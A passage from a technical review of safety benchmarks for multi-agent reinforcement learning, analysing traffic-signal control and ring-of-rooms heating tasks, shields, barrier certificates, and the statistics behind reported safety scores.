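| Fixed timing, 30-second greens | 0.67 s | 0.61 s |
| Max-pressure, greens of at least 5 seconds | 1.09 s | 40.73 s |
| Max-pressure, greens of at least 15 seconds | 0.00 s | 0.53 s |
| Max-pressure that weighs the cost of switching | 1.64 s | 1.42 s |

With 5-second greens, each switch now loses 7 seconds to yellow, red in all directions and the slow start. Su and Deng calculate that the junction then has effective green only 42% of the time. The number of cars that got through fell by about 8%. Because Su and Deng changed two things at once, the table alone doesn't prove that lost time caused the drop. But random arrivals didn't hurt fixed timing, and max-pressure recovered with longer greens, so frequent switching is by far the most likely cause.

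This also affects how good a learned controller looks. In the default model, Su and Deng's best learned controller had an average queue penalty of 5.2 per step. Max-pressure scored 24.6 with 5-second greens and 7.9 with 15-second greens. The learned controller's penalty is lower in both comparisons, but the first comparison alone makes it look almost five times as good. With lost time and random arrivals, the penalties were 8.9 for the learned controller and 11.3 for max-pressure with 15-second greens.

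Researchers have since adapted max-pressure to such problems. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) cites versions that account for switching losses, prioritize buses or limit traffic entering a congested area.

Su and Deng recommend LightSim for quick experiments on the grounds that it ranks controllers in the same order as SUMO. This holds for some of their tests. On a single junction, three learning algorithms came out in the same order in both simulators. On the four-by-four grid, though, their own figures for the number of vehicles that got through contradict it:

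| Simulator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightSim | self-organising lights (18,879) | fixed timing (18,523) | max-pressure (17,668) |
| SUMO | max-pressure (16,462) | fixed timing (16,063) | self-organising lights (16,010) |

Self-organising lights extend a green while more cars are approaching. The two simulators rank the three controllers in exactly opposite orders. Some of the differences are small, and about 16,200 of the vehicles in the LightSim counts never passed through the junctions, so they are not evidence about the controllers. When Su and Deng trained two learning algorithms on the grid, the two simulators again gave opposite rankings. They attribute that reversal to differences in what the agents observed and in how each simulator calculated rewards. For a nine-junction task, the rankings that matter are those on a network of junctions, where the simulators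 agree least.

### Queue limits and road safety

"No queue ever exceeds 20 cars" is a safety property in the logical sense, which is easy to confuse with physical safety. When the property is violated, people wait longer. A long queue can contribute to danger, for example by blocking an ambulance, but it is not itself an accident. A controller could also keep every queue short and still give pedestrians too little time to cross.

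The most dangerous mistake would be to give green to conflicting streams of traffic. Learned controllers usually cannot do this, because the agent only chooses among phases the designer has permitted. Whatever the agent chooses, VissimRL also inserts the yellow light and a period of red in all directions, and enforces minimum and maximum green times. In such a simulator, even an untrained agent that acts at random never shows conflicting greens, so their absence is no evidence that an agent has learned anything about safety.

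Signal cabinets at real junctions in North America have a further safeguard, a separate device called the conflict monitor, which reads the voltages that go to the lamps. If two conflicting movements have green at once, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the junction to flashing. It has its own list of compatible movements, which the timing policy cannot change. It works the same way whether the timing comes from a fixed plan, max-pressure or a neural network, and it also catches wiring faults that no policy could detect.

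Minimum green times matter for pedestrians, who usually cross one road while traffic on the other has green. Chang and colleagues used a minimum of 5 seconds, and *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* used 10 seconds, explicitly to protect vulnerable road users. At 1.2 metres per second, a pedestrian walks 6 metres in 5 seconds and 12 metres in 10. Neither minimum is long enough to cross a wide road unless the pedestrian signal has its own timing.

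A queue limit can conflict with the time pedestrians need to cross. If a car arrives every two seconds on a two-lane approach, the 45-second red that Sadigh and colleagues require for their crossing would leave 22 cars waiting, which breaks a limit of 20. An agent rewarded only for short queues will learn to end the red early if the simulator allows it, so the designer has to make the crossing time a fixed rule or include it in the formula.

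Crashes can also happen when every light works correctly. At many junctions, drivers turning left on green have to find a gap in oncoming traffic. Traffic engineers call this a *permitted* left turn, as opposed to a *protected* one, where the oncoming traffic has red. Permitted turns reduce delay but are more dangerous. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) found that learned controllers caused more simulated collisions than conventional ones, on both artificial and real-world traffic data.

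As a remedy, Du and colleagues took rules from the US Federal Signal Timing Manual and tried several ways to build them into a learned controller. Under one rule, a permitted left turn is unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic, the speed that only 15% of drivers exceed, is above 45 miles per hour. One method is a filter, which works much like the shields on the grid. If the agent chooses a phase with an unsafe permitted turn, the filter turns the left-turn signal red and leaves the rest of the phase unchanged. The filter can make training unstable if it intervenes too often. Another method adds a penalty during training when the agent's preferences differ from the safe choice, but the penalty needs tuning for each junction.

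SafeLight had over 99% fewer collisions than the learned controller it modifies, and about 30% less waiting than fixed timing. Collisions are much closer than any queue limit to what most people mean by a safe traffic light. The filter guarantees that the signals follow the rules. Du and colleagues call this a guarantee of safety because the agent doesn't have to learn the safe action, but crashes still depend on how good the rules are and on how drivers behave, since a driver who runs a red light can still hit somebody.

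The word "shield" does not settle what kind of safety a method provides either. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, put shields on traffic lights that can override the controller's choice of phase, but their aim is to balance queues. If $n$, $s$, $e$ and $w$ are the numbers of cars waiting on the four approaches, the shield tries to keep

$$\big|\max(n,s) - \max(e,w)\big|$$

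small, and it pays a fixed cost each time it overrides the controller. With queues of 8 and 3 on one road and 2 and 5 on the other, the imbalance is $8 - 5 = 3$. The shield forbids nothing outright, unlike the shields on the grid. It accepts some imbalance when the cost of intervening is higher.

Pranger and colleagues tested the shield on a crossing with fixed 20-second greens. After 500 seconds, traffic shifted so that 65% of cars came from one direction. The shield detected the change, updated its model every 500 seconds and reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude. Shields at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki had a similar effect when a blocked highway sent cars onto side streets. In a third test, the shield gave priority to buses, which waited less while other traffic waited longer. These are useful results about congestion, but the fixed plans could not react to the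 changes.

Their method is also fast, because it treats the controller as predictable on average. An earlier method treated it as an opponent, much as Kazemi and colleagues treat an agent's neighbours. When the model distinguished up to nine cars per road, the earlier method took 632 seconds to compute a shield and the new one took 0.16 seconds. However, the new method's shield has no worst-case guarantee.

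Temporal logic can express road safety too, but the formulas then have to refer to individual vehicles. Nour and Zaki check simulated highway traffic against requirements of this kind. One of them is that no car ever brakes too hard or too abruptly:

$$\Box\,\big(a > -7.7 \;\wedge\; j > -9.9\big),$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration in metres per second squared and $j$ is its jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. Other formulas cover speed limits and the distance to the car ahead. LightSim could not check any of them, because it stores only the density of traffic in each cell, and Su and Deng advise researchers who study vehicle-level safety to use a simulator with individual vehicles.

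## Heating rooms that share walls

In the room-temperature task, each agent's heater also warms the rooms next door because heat passes through the shared walls. The agent can't block this heat, whereas a traffic light can hold cars back.

### The temperature equation

The model describes each room by a single number, its temperature, and updates all the rooms at once. Let $T^j_k$ be the temperature of room $j$ at step $k$, and let $u^j_k$ be its heater setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The equation of Kazemi and colleagues is

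$$T^j_{k+1} = T^j_k + \alpha\,(T^{j+1}_k + T^{j-1}_k - 2T^j_k) + \beta\,(T^e - T^j_k) + \gamma\,(T^h - T^j_k)\,u^j_k.$$

Three terms change the temperature:

- **Walls between rooms.** The room gains heat from warmer neighbours and loses it to colder ones, with $\alpha = 0.45$.
- **Outside wall.** The room loses heat to the outdoors, where $T^e = -1$ °C, with $\beta = 0.045$.
- **Heater.** The heater is at $T^h = 50$ °C and has $\gamma = 0.09$. It adds less heat to a warm room than to a cold one.

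If every room is at 20 degrees, no heat flows between them. Each room loses $0.045 \times 21 = 0.945$ degrees per step to the outdoors, and a heater at full power adds $0.09 \times 30 = 2.7$. A setting of $0.945/2.7 = 0.35$ therefore holds the building at 20 degrees.

These constants make a room's next temperature depend almost entirely on its neighbours. Each neighbour's temperature has a weight of 0.45, while the room's own has only $0.055 - 0.09u$. Suppose the rooms around the ring alternate between 17 and 23 degrees, with every heater at 0.395. One step later, the cold rooms are at 22.8 degrees and the warm ones at 17.5, so they have almost swapped temperatures, whereas real rooms would drift towards a common temperature.

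Above a heater setting of 0.61, a room's own weight is negative, so the warmer the room is now, the cooler it will be at the next step. Kazemi and colleagues allow settings up to 1, but the paper from which they took the equation limits the heaters to 0.6, which keeps the weight from becoming negative.

### Sixteen rooms in a ring

Each of the sixteen rooms must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and enter the 21–22 band at least once. At each stage of training, Kazemi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and plotted the share of successful runs with a 95% confidence interval. For heaters that receive no information from their neighbours, they plotted the results of independent Q-learning beside their own.

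The published equation has no random term, so if a fixed policy succeeds in some runs and fails in others, the difference must come from something else, such as random starting temperatures or noise in the code. The paper doesn't give the starting temperatures, which makes the score hard to interpret because some are much easier to start from than others. For example, a room that starts at 21.5 degrees has already met the "eventually" half of its requirement if the first reading counts.

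### A heater with a fixed setting

A short calculation from the published constants shows that the noise-free task has a very simple solution. Set every heater to the same value $u$ and never change it. Collecting terms gives

$$T^j_{k+1} = (0.055 - 0.09u)\,T^j_k + 0.45\,T^{j-1}_k + 0.45\,T^{j+1}_k + (4.5u - 0.045).$$

With $u = 15/38$, or about 0.395, this becomes

$$T^j_{k+1} = 0.0195\,T^j_k + 0.45\,T^{j-1}_k + 0.45\,T^{j+1}_k + 0.0805 \times 21.5.$$

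The four weights are positive and add up to 1, so each room's new temperature is a weighted average of its current temperature, those of its two neighbours, and 21.5 degrees. If all four values lie between 17 and 23 degrees, their average does too, so no room can leave the permitted range.

The same equation shows when the rooms reach the narrower band. Let $D_k$ be the largest distance of any room from 21.5 degrees at step $k$. The fixed 21.5 contributes nothing to this distance, and the other three weights add up to 0.9195, so

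$$D_{k+1} \le 0.9195\,D_k.$$

The worst permitted start is 17 degrees, which gives $D_0 = 4.5$. After 27 steps the distance is at most $4.5 \times 0.9195^{27} \approx 0.47$, so every room is between 21 and 22 degrees and stays there. The satisfaction probability is exactly 1 without sensors, communication or learning, whether there are sixteen rooms or a million.

The calculation assumes that every room starts between 17 and 23 degrees. This is a minor restriction, since a room that starts outside the range has already failed if the first reading counts. The calculation also assumes that the heater settings are continuous, as in the published equation. Any constant setting from 0.385 to 0.409 meets the requirement, so a heater with settings in steps of 0.1 could still use 0.4. A heater limited to 0, 0.5 and 1 would have no suitable constant setting.

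With the setting fixed at 0.395, the rooms stay between 17 and 23 degrees as long as the disturbance to each room lies between −0.36 and +0.12 degrees at every step.

Kazemi and colleagues use local games to derive a guarantee, a lower bound equal to the product of the rooms' worst-case success probabilities. The easy solution doesn't carry over to this guarantee. Suppose an opponent chooses the neighbours' temperatures, restricted only by the neighbours' own requirements. It can meet those requirements by holding both neighbours at 17 degrees except for raising each to 21 degrees once, at different steps.

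With its heater at full power, a room reaches at most 19.2 degrees while both neighbouring rooms are at 17, and at most 20.96 when one of them is at 21. A room that starts outside the 21–22 band therefore never enters it, whatever its agent does. Its local value and the lower bound for the ring are both 0, even though a fixed setting satisfies the requirement every time.

The "always" half does not have this problem, because any constant setting between 0.273 and 0.444 keeps a room within 17–23 degrees, whatever its neighbours do inside that range. The "eventually" half fails because the neighbours' guarantees are too weak to help. A coarse model that ruled out the opponent's sudden temperature changes could improve the bound. The weak bound does not affect the probabilities that Kazemi and colleagues plot, which come from simulated runs.

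### From movable heaters to one heater per room

*Benchmarks for Hybrid Systems Verification* (Ansgar Fehnker and Franjo Ivančić, 2004) described an early version of the task that was harder to control, in which a house had fewer heaters than rooms. Thermostats switched the heaters on and off, and a heater could move to an adjacent room that had become too cold. The house is a hybrid system, one that combines continuous change (the temperatures) with sudden switches (the heaters).

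The later versions have one heater per room, so all the rooms can be heated at once. Kazemi and colleagues took their equation and constants from *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017). Meyer and colleagues had adapted the equation from a 2016 paper on decentralised control by Pola, Pepe and Di Benedetto.

The task suits verification researchers because they can make the ring as long as they like while each part stays simple. Every room has one temperature, one heater and two neighbours. Meyer and colleagues show that the work grows in proportion to the number of rooms when separate controllers each model only their own room, rather than exponentially as it does with a central controller.

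Limiting the heaters to 0.6 also ensures that raising any temperature or heater setting never lowers a room's next temperature. A program can therefore find the range of possible next temperatures from a range of current ones by checking only the coldest and warmest cases.

### Separate models and overlapping models

Meyer and colleagues looked for controllers guaranteed to keep every room within its comfort range for ever. Their programs divided each range into small intervals and treated each interval as one state. They compared three ways of dividing the building:

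- One central model contains every room and every heater.
- Separate models contain one room each. The neighbours may be anywhere within their own comfort ranges.
- Overlapping models also contain one heater each, but they include the temperatures of both neighbours, which the local controller can observe.

The first test had four rooms with comfort ranges of 17–22, 19–22, 20–23 and 20–22 degrees. Each heater had four settings. The table gives the share of temperature combinations from which each method could guarantee safety, with the computing time in brackets.

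| Intervals per room | Central model | Overlapping models | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% (5.5 s) | 0% (0.2 s) | 0% (0.07 s) |
| 10 | 89% (210 s) | 87% (0.6 s) | 0% (0.06 s) |
| 20 | 91% (5.1 hours) | 90% (3.8 s) | 0% (0.4 s) |

The program never found a controller with separate models. Overlapping models let it do almost as well as the central method in a tiny fraction of the time, if the intervals were not too coarse.

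The fourth room, for example, must stay within a range of 2 degrees. Its neighbours have ranges of 5 and 3 degrees, so they can shift its next temperature by $0.45 \times (5+3) = 3.6$ degrees. No single heater setting keeps the room within its range at both extremes, so the controller needs information about how warm the neighbouring rooms are.

A second test, with twenty rooms that each had to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, showed the same pattern. With separate models, the program ran for 0.12 seconds and found no controller. With overlapping models, it took about 3 seconds to find one that works from every permitted temperature. Using a central model was not feasible.

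Here, though, the separate models fail because the available settings are too coarsely spaced. Neighbours between 19 and 21 degrees can shift a room by 1.8 degrees, which just fits within the permitted range of 2 degrees. A constant setting between 0.323 and 0.379 keeps a room in range without any information about its neighbours. Meyer and colleagues allowed only 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, none of which falls in that window. Six evenly spaced settings over the same range would have included 0.36, and separate models would have been enough.

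The four-room test is much better evidence for overlapping models than the twenty-room test, because the larger building is easier to control. All its rooms have the same comfort range, so one constant setting suits them all.

### What a ring of 1,000 rooms shows

Later papers studied much larger rings. In *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems*, Swikir and Zamani (2018) kept 1,000 rooms between 19 and 21 degrees. Their method replaces each room with a simplified model with finitely many states, and limits the error for the whole ring. That error depends on the largest error of any one room, not the sum, so it doesn't grow as rooms are added. Building the model of a room took 0.048 seconds, and computing its controller took another 0.001 seconds.

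*From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) also used 1,000 rooms but added noise. *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) used 300 rooms, with noise proportional to temperature. *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching* (Lavaei and Frazzoli, 2022) used 200 rooms and an outdoor temperature that switched at random between −15 and −20 degrees.

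*Symbolic Abstractions with Guarantees* (Lavaei, 2023) treats the model, rather than the weather, as unknown. It builds controllers for 100 rooms from sampled data, and its guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. Because the method samples each room separately, the data it needs grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of rooms.

The number of rooms is a poor measure of difficulty unless one also knows the coupling, meaning how strongly a room's next temperature depends on its neighbours. If both neighbours can be anywhere in a comfort range of width $w$, they can shift the room's next temperature by up to $2\alpha w$:

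| Paper | Rooms | Coupling $\alpha$ | Comfort range | Largest shift by the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 16 | 0.45 | 17–23 °C | 5.4 °C |
| Meyer and colleagues | 20 | 0.45 | 19–21 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Swikir and Zamani | 1,000 | 0.45 | 19–21 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Lavaei and Frazzoli | 200 | 0.005 | 17–23 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Anand and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.005 | 17–23 °C | 0.06 °C |

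The ring of 300 rooms also has a coupling of 0.005, which is so weak that the rooms hardly affect one another. In the noisy ring of 1,000 rooms, a heater at full power would warm a room at 20 degrees by 3.6 degrees per step, while the neighbours could change its temperature by at most 0.06 degrees. Controlling this ring is therefore very nearly the same problem as heating 1,000 separate rooms.

Swikir and Zamani's ring shows that large examples need not have weak coupling. But it has no noise, and a fixed setting also solves it. The heaters have settings in steps of 0.01, so all of them can be kept at 0.35. Each new temperature is then a weighted average of the room's current temperature, its neighbours' temperatures and 20 degrees, so if all rooms start between 19 and 21 degrees, they stay in that range.

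The papers also differ in how long the rooms must stay comfortable. The earlier learning method of Lavaei and colleagues kept twenty rooms within a much narrower range, 17 to 18 degrees, but only for 45 minutes, modelled as five steps.

### A certified probability and a constant setting

In Anand and colleagues' ring of 1,000 rooms, every room starts between 19.5 and 20 degrees and must stay between 17 and 23 for ten steps. The outdoor temperature is −15 degrees and the heaters are at 45. The coefficients are 0.06 for the outside wall and 0.145 for the heater. Each room's temperature also receives a random disturbance of $0.1\,\varsigma$ at every step, which is the obvious reason to want a controller that reacts to temperature.

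Their proof uses a *barrier certificate*, a function of the temperatures that is small at the start and large wherever a room has left its range. For one room the function is

$$B(T) = 0.7659\,T^2 - 30.24\,T + 298.5.$$

The function is at most 0.13 for the permitted starting temperatures and at least 4.4 outside the comfort range. The controller limits the function's average growth per step to a small amount. Because the function starts low and rises slowly on average, it is unlikely to reach 4.4 soon. From these constants, Anand and colleagues calculate that the probability of leaving the range is at most 0.054, so the probability of success is at least 0.946, which they round to 0.95.

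With a constant setting of 0.58, each new temperature is a weighted average of the room's temperature, its neighbours' temperatures and 20 degrees, plus the disturbance. The weight on 20 degrees is 0.144, which pulls the room back towards 20 after every disturbance. If $\varsigma$ has a standard normal distribution, the random part of the temperature has a standard deviation below 0.2 degrees, and the expected temperature is always at least 15 standard deviations from the limits at 17 and 23. Adding up the risk over 1,000 rooms and ten steps gives a failure probability below $10^{-40}$.

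The certified controller is itself nearly constant. Its setting, $0.8 - 0.012\,T$, falls only from 0.60 in a room at 17 degrees to 0.52 in a room at 23. Nearly all of the gap between 0.95 and the true success probability therefore comes from the proof rather than the control. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative compared with simulation. Because the function is quadratic, its average depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, so the proof cannot use the fact that very large disturbances are extremely rare under a normal distribution.

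Going from one room to 1,000 creates a further problem, because the value for the ring is the largest of the rooms' values. When every room is at the temperature where $B$ is lowest, the definition requires this largest value to average at most about 0.02 after the next step. With normal noise, at least one of the 1,000 rooms nearly always receives an unusually large disturbance, so the average is about 0.1. The published constants therefore don't prove the figure of 0.95 for the whole ring under normal noise, although the figure holds by a very wide margin.

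Lavaei and Frazzoli's certificate has a different gap, in that it could miss a single cold room. They report a probability of at least 0.94 that their 200 rooms stay comfortable for 100 steps. Their function adds up the values of all the rooms, and the proof limits the probability that the total reaches 860. A room that has just dropped below 17 degrees adds only about 6, so the total could stay under 860 even though that room is too cold. The bound does cover the case in which all 200 rooms are outside their range at once.

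### The proof method and the control problem

A researcher who works on such proofs could reply that the task is meant to test whether a method can prove something about a large system by examining one part at a time. An easy control problem is useful for this because a good controller certainly exists. If the method finds none, or certifies a low probability, the method is at fault. For example, separate models failed in the ring of twenty rooms, even though the fixed setting shows that a solution existed.

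Papers whose main result is a proof have a fair reason to use this test, even if the controller is trivial. Simulating 1,000 rooms with one setting doesn't prove that the setting works from every starting temperature. The short argument about weighted averages does prove it, but only for a simple equation and identical rooms. A general proof method should also work without that shortcut, and adding rooms shows how the effort it requires grows.

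The defence works less well for rings with weak coupling. A method that builds its proof one part at a time has to account for the influence of the other parts, and at a coupling of 0.005 there is hardly any. The strongly coupled ring of sixteen rooms is a more demanding test of the proof. There, the worst-case bound can fall to 0 even though the control problem is easy.

It also covers less of what Kazemi and colleagues set out to show, since they present a learning method as well as a bound. Their agents don't know the equation used to calculate the fixed setting. But someone without the equation could find that 0.4 works by simulating the ring at the eleven settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to coordinate, and testing whether a method beats a trivial one requires a harder version of the task.

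Some older versions of the heating problem would be better tests of cooperation. In the four-room building of Meyer and colleagues, the rooms have different comfort ranges, and a heater controlled without regard to its neighbours can't be guaranteed to keep its room in range. Fehnker and Ivančić's house has fewer heaters than rooms, so the controllers have to decide which rooms go without.

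## What the reported scores measure

Papers on these tasks offer several different quantities as evidence of safety, and two results that look alike may not be comparable. Four are common:

| Quantity | What it covers | Papers that give it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that no violation can occur | every run of a model | Adalat and colleagues, Brorholt and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues |
| Proved lower bound on the satisfaction probability | all runs of a model, weighted by how likely they are | Kazemi and colleagues (as a formula), Lavaei and colleagues, Anand and colleagues |
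| Share of simulated runs that met the requirement | the runs in the sample | Kazemi and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues |
| Reward of agents behind a proved shield | performance only | Adalat and colleagues |

Kazemi and colleagues don't give the value of their product bound for any of the three tasks. Their plots show how often the trained agents succeeded in simulation.

In their main comparison, Adalat and colleagues plot only reward, reasoning that the shields already prevent violations. The curves show how much the agents earn within the shields' limits, but they are not evidence of safety, because a faulty shield that let a few violations through could produce nearly the same curves.

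### What 1,000 runs can show

Each point that Kazemi and colleagues plot for the heating and traffic tasks comes from 1,000 simulated runs. If the share of successes is $\hat p$, the textbook 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{1000}}.$$

A score of 0.90 therefore has an interval from about 0.88 to 0.92, which is precise enough to show whether the agents are improving.

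The appendix has separate plots for individual rooms and traffic lights, but the main heating plot does not show whether one room or all sixteen had to meet the requirement for a run to count as a success. This matters because if each room succeeds in 95% of runs, all sixteen succeed together in anywhere from 20% to 95% of runs, depending on how much their failures coincide.

A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula above gives an interval of zero width when $\hat p = 1$, as if 1,000 runs had established certainty. Let $p$ be the true probability of a violation in one run. The chance that 1,000 independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance is at least 5% as long as

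$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

So after 1,000 clean runs, a violation rate of up to about 0.3% per run is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. (Statisticians call the shortcut $3/n$ the "rule of three". A two-sided interval puts the limit slightly higher, at 0.37%.)

What this means for a traffic light depends on how long a run lasts. If each of the 100 steps took 10 seconds, a run would last 1,000 seconds and a day would contain 86.4 of them. With a violation rate of 0.3% per run, the chance of at least one violation per day at one intersection would be

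$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{86.4} \approx 0.23.$$

The result is sensitive to the length of a step:

| Length of a step | Runs in a day | Chance of at least one violation in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 864 | 93% |
| 5 seconds | 173 | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 86 | 23% |
| 15 seconds | 58 | 16% |

These are the highest risks consistent with the clean test, not estimates of the actual risk, which could be zero. The calculation also treats the day as a series of independent runs that each start fresh, but on a street, each period starts with the queues left over from the one before. A queue that starts empty and grows by one car every six steps has 16 cars after 100 steps, so it passes the test every time but would break the limit of 20 about 26 steps later. Violations may also cluster in the rush hour, which would make any given day less likely to have one for the same average rate.

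Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million would take about 3.0 million runs without a violation, the solution to $(1-10^{-6})^n = 0.05$. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. With 10-second steps, three million runs amount to 95 years of traffic, so nobody could run this test at one real junction. It is feasible in simulation, since LightSim could run the 300 million steps for a single junction in about four hours. Such a low rate would be far too strict if a violation meant a queue of 21 cars, but not if it meant a collision.

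The 0.3% limit applies only to a policy chosen before the test. Suppose a researcher tests twenty policies, each with a true violation rate of 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of a clean score, so the chance that at least one policy gets a clean score is 64%. The researcher would need new runs to support a claim about a policy chosen for its clean score.

Random runs are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one starting state in 5,000 leads to a failure, 1,000 random starts have an 82% chance of missing every such state. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) therefore choose starting states where the agents' estimates of future reward disagree. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return, so a large gap suggests that they may fail to coordinate. In most of the configurations tested,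 these starts exposed more failures than random ones, where a failure is an unusually low total reward rather than a broken specification. The failure rate among selected starts is a poor estimate of the overall rate, so testers who also want the overall rate still need random samples.

### What a proof depends on

Researchers who work on shields can reply that they don't need to sample runs, because a proof covers every run of the model, including those that three million simulations would miss. This argument is strong for very rare violations, and it explains why Adalat and colleagues see no need to plot violations for shielded agents.

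Their theorems do have conditions, however:

- The finite model behind the proof must include every next state that matters to the requirement, and it must label each state correctly.
- Every episode must start in a state that the certificate covers.
- Each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations, and it must choose one of them at every step.
- The agents may switch to a different contract only between episodes.

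The proof depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely each one is. If the modeller puts the chance of a robot slipping at 1% when it is really 10%, the guarantee still holds. A lower bound such as 0.95 could be wrong after the same error, because it depends on the probabilities. Both kinds of proof can fail if the model leaves out slipping altogether.

Simulated runs can check some of these conditions with little effort. A single violation by a shielded agent would reveal an error in the model, the code or the choice of starting states. That is a good reason to report the number of violations even when a theorem implies there should be none, especially since Melcer and colleagues found serious bugs in early versions of their own models. These runs don't test whether the simulator matches a real system.

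The theorem of Kazemi and colleagues gives a formula for a guarantee but not a certified number, because no finite amount of training proves that the learned opponent has found the worst behaviour. A researcher could get a certified number by fixing the learned policy and computing the worst opponent exactly from a known model, as Lavaei and colleagues did for a road segment.

### The comparison with independent Q-learning

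In their appendix, Kazemi and colleagues compare their method with independent Q-learning. They report the results only as plots, with no numbers in the text, and the captions identify the two methods only for the heating task. In the heating comparison, no heater receives information from its neighbours.

Giving both methods the same information helps isolate the effect of the training partner. An independent learner trains beside neighbours that are also learning, whereas an agent in Kazemi and colleagues' method trains against an opponent that tries to make it fail. If the second agent scores higher, training against the opponent may be the reason, but better tuning could produce the same result. The comparison does not measure the value of communication, because the agents do not communicate in either method.

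The reported scores also don't test the main promise of the assume-guarantee method, that an agent will cope with any neighbours that keep their side of the contract. The plotted scores come from ordinary runs in which each agent works beside others trained in the same way. A more demanding test would place a trained heater between heaters from a different training run, or between rooms whose temperatures an adversary varies within the permitted range. An independent learner might do badly in such a test because it may have come to rely on how its particular neighbours behave.

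Several useful baselines are missing. A constant heater setting and a fixed timing plan would show how much of each score can be reached without learning. A central controller with full information would show how much the agents lose by acting on local information. Without these baselines, a score of 0.90 is hard to judge. It would be poor if the constant setting scored 1, and excellent if the central controller scored 0.91.

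Adalat and colleagues tested 15 variants of their algorithms and baselines. These include independent learners, teams that share information during training, methods that penalise cost, and a centrally controlled, shielded team that serves as an upper reference for reward.

### Tests that a trivial policy can pass

A test is informative only if good methods and trivial ones get different scores. One way to check this is to withhold information that the task supposedly requires. *SMAC*, a popular set of battles from the video game StarCraft, is supposed to test how agents act on partial observations. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), earlier research had found that policies could solve many of the original SMAC maps using only a count of time steps. The paper adds an example from *MaBrax*, a set of simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different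 agents. In some configurations, agents that observed nothing, not even the time step, still earned a non-trivial reward.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, made a similar check on 37 cooperative scenarios. They trained agents with and without memory under matched conditions and compared their returns. Memory reliably helped in only 43% of the scenarios, although researchers often use these benchmarks to study agents that must remember what they can no longer see. (With a limited number of training runs, a small benefit could escape the statistical test, so some of the other scenarios may reward memory slightly.)

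The equivalent check for the heating and traffic tasks would be to remove the neighbours' labels. If the satisfaction probability stays the same, the task does not test whether agents can use information from their neighbours. Kazemi and colleagues already have heating results with and without communication, which is most of what this check requires.

A test can also be too easy or too hard to distinguish between methods. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safety tasks for single simulated robots. On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, a learner that ignored the safety cost still stayed within the limit, so those two tasks can be used to compare methods on reward but not on safety. In two games used by Gross and colleagues, the built-in failure condition occurred in every recorded episode, so every testing method had the same failure rate. This is one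 reason they judged failures by reward instead.

For the traffic task, a researcher could avoid both extremes by increasing demand step by step. The informative range of demand starts where a fixed timing plan begins to fail and ends where no controller can succeed.

### Seeds, settings and code

The intervals from 1,000 simulated runs apply to one set of trained policies. Training is also random, because the neural network starts with random weights and the agents explore at random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and a different seed can produce a much better or worse policy. Suppose half of all training runs lead to a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 and the other half to one with 0.60. A researcher who trains once and gets the better policy will report 0.99 with a margin of less than 0.01. The interval will be correct for that policy, but it won't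 measure how well the method usually works. Kazemi and colleagues show 20 training runs for the grid but mention no repeated training for the other two tasks.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much seeds matter by training eight methods with 20 seeds each. With two seeds, the 95% interval for a method's final score extended about 90% of the mean in each direction, averaged over the tasks. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was misleadingly narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

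A single setting can also change the ranking. In a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the limit on how far each update may change the policy. The rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had scored higher.

Scores can depend on the code even when two programs nominally run the same algorithm. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five implementations of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 56 Atari games. Three beat human performance in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. When Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of its algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also found large differences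 between implementations of deep Q-learning, the family that includes the methods of Kazemi and colleagues. For example, one program began to reduce random exploration immediately, while another waited until much later. These were single-agent games, but nothing about having several agents would remove such differences.

Results also change from task to task. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took algorithms that lead on StarCraft battles and simulated football and tested them on tasks with no opposing team, including Pressure Plate and the RWARE warehouse. Many of these algorithms did worse than standard baselines. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a multi-agent method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward design, implementation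 detail or seed.

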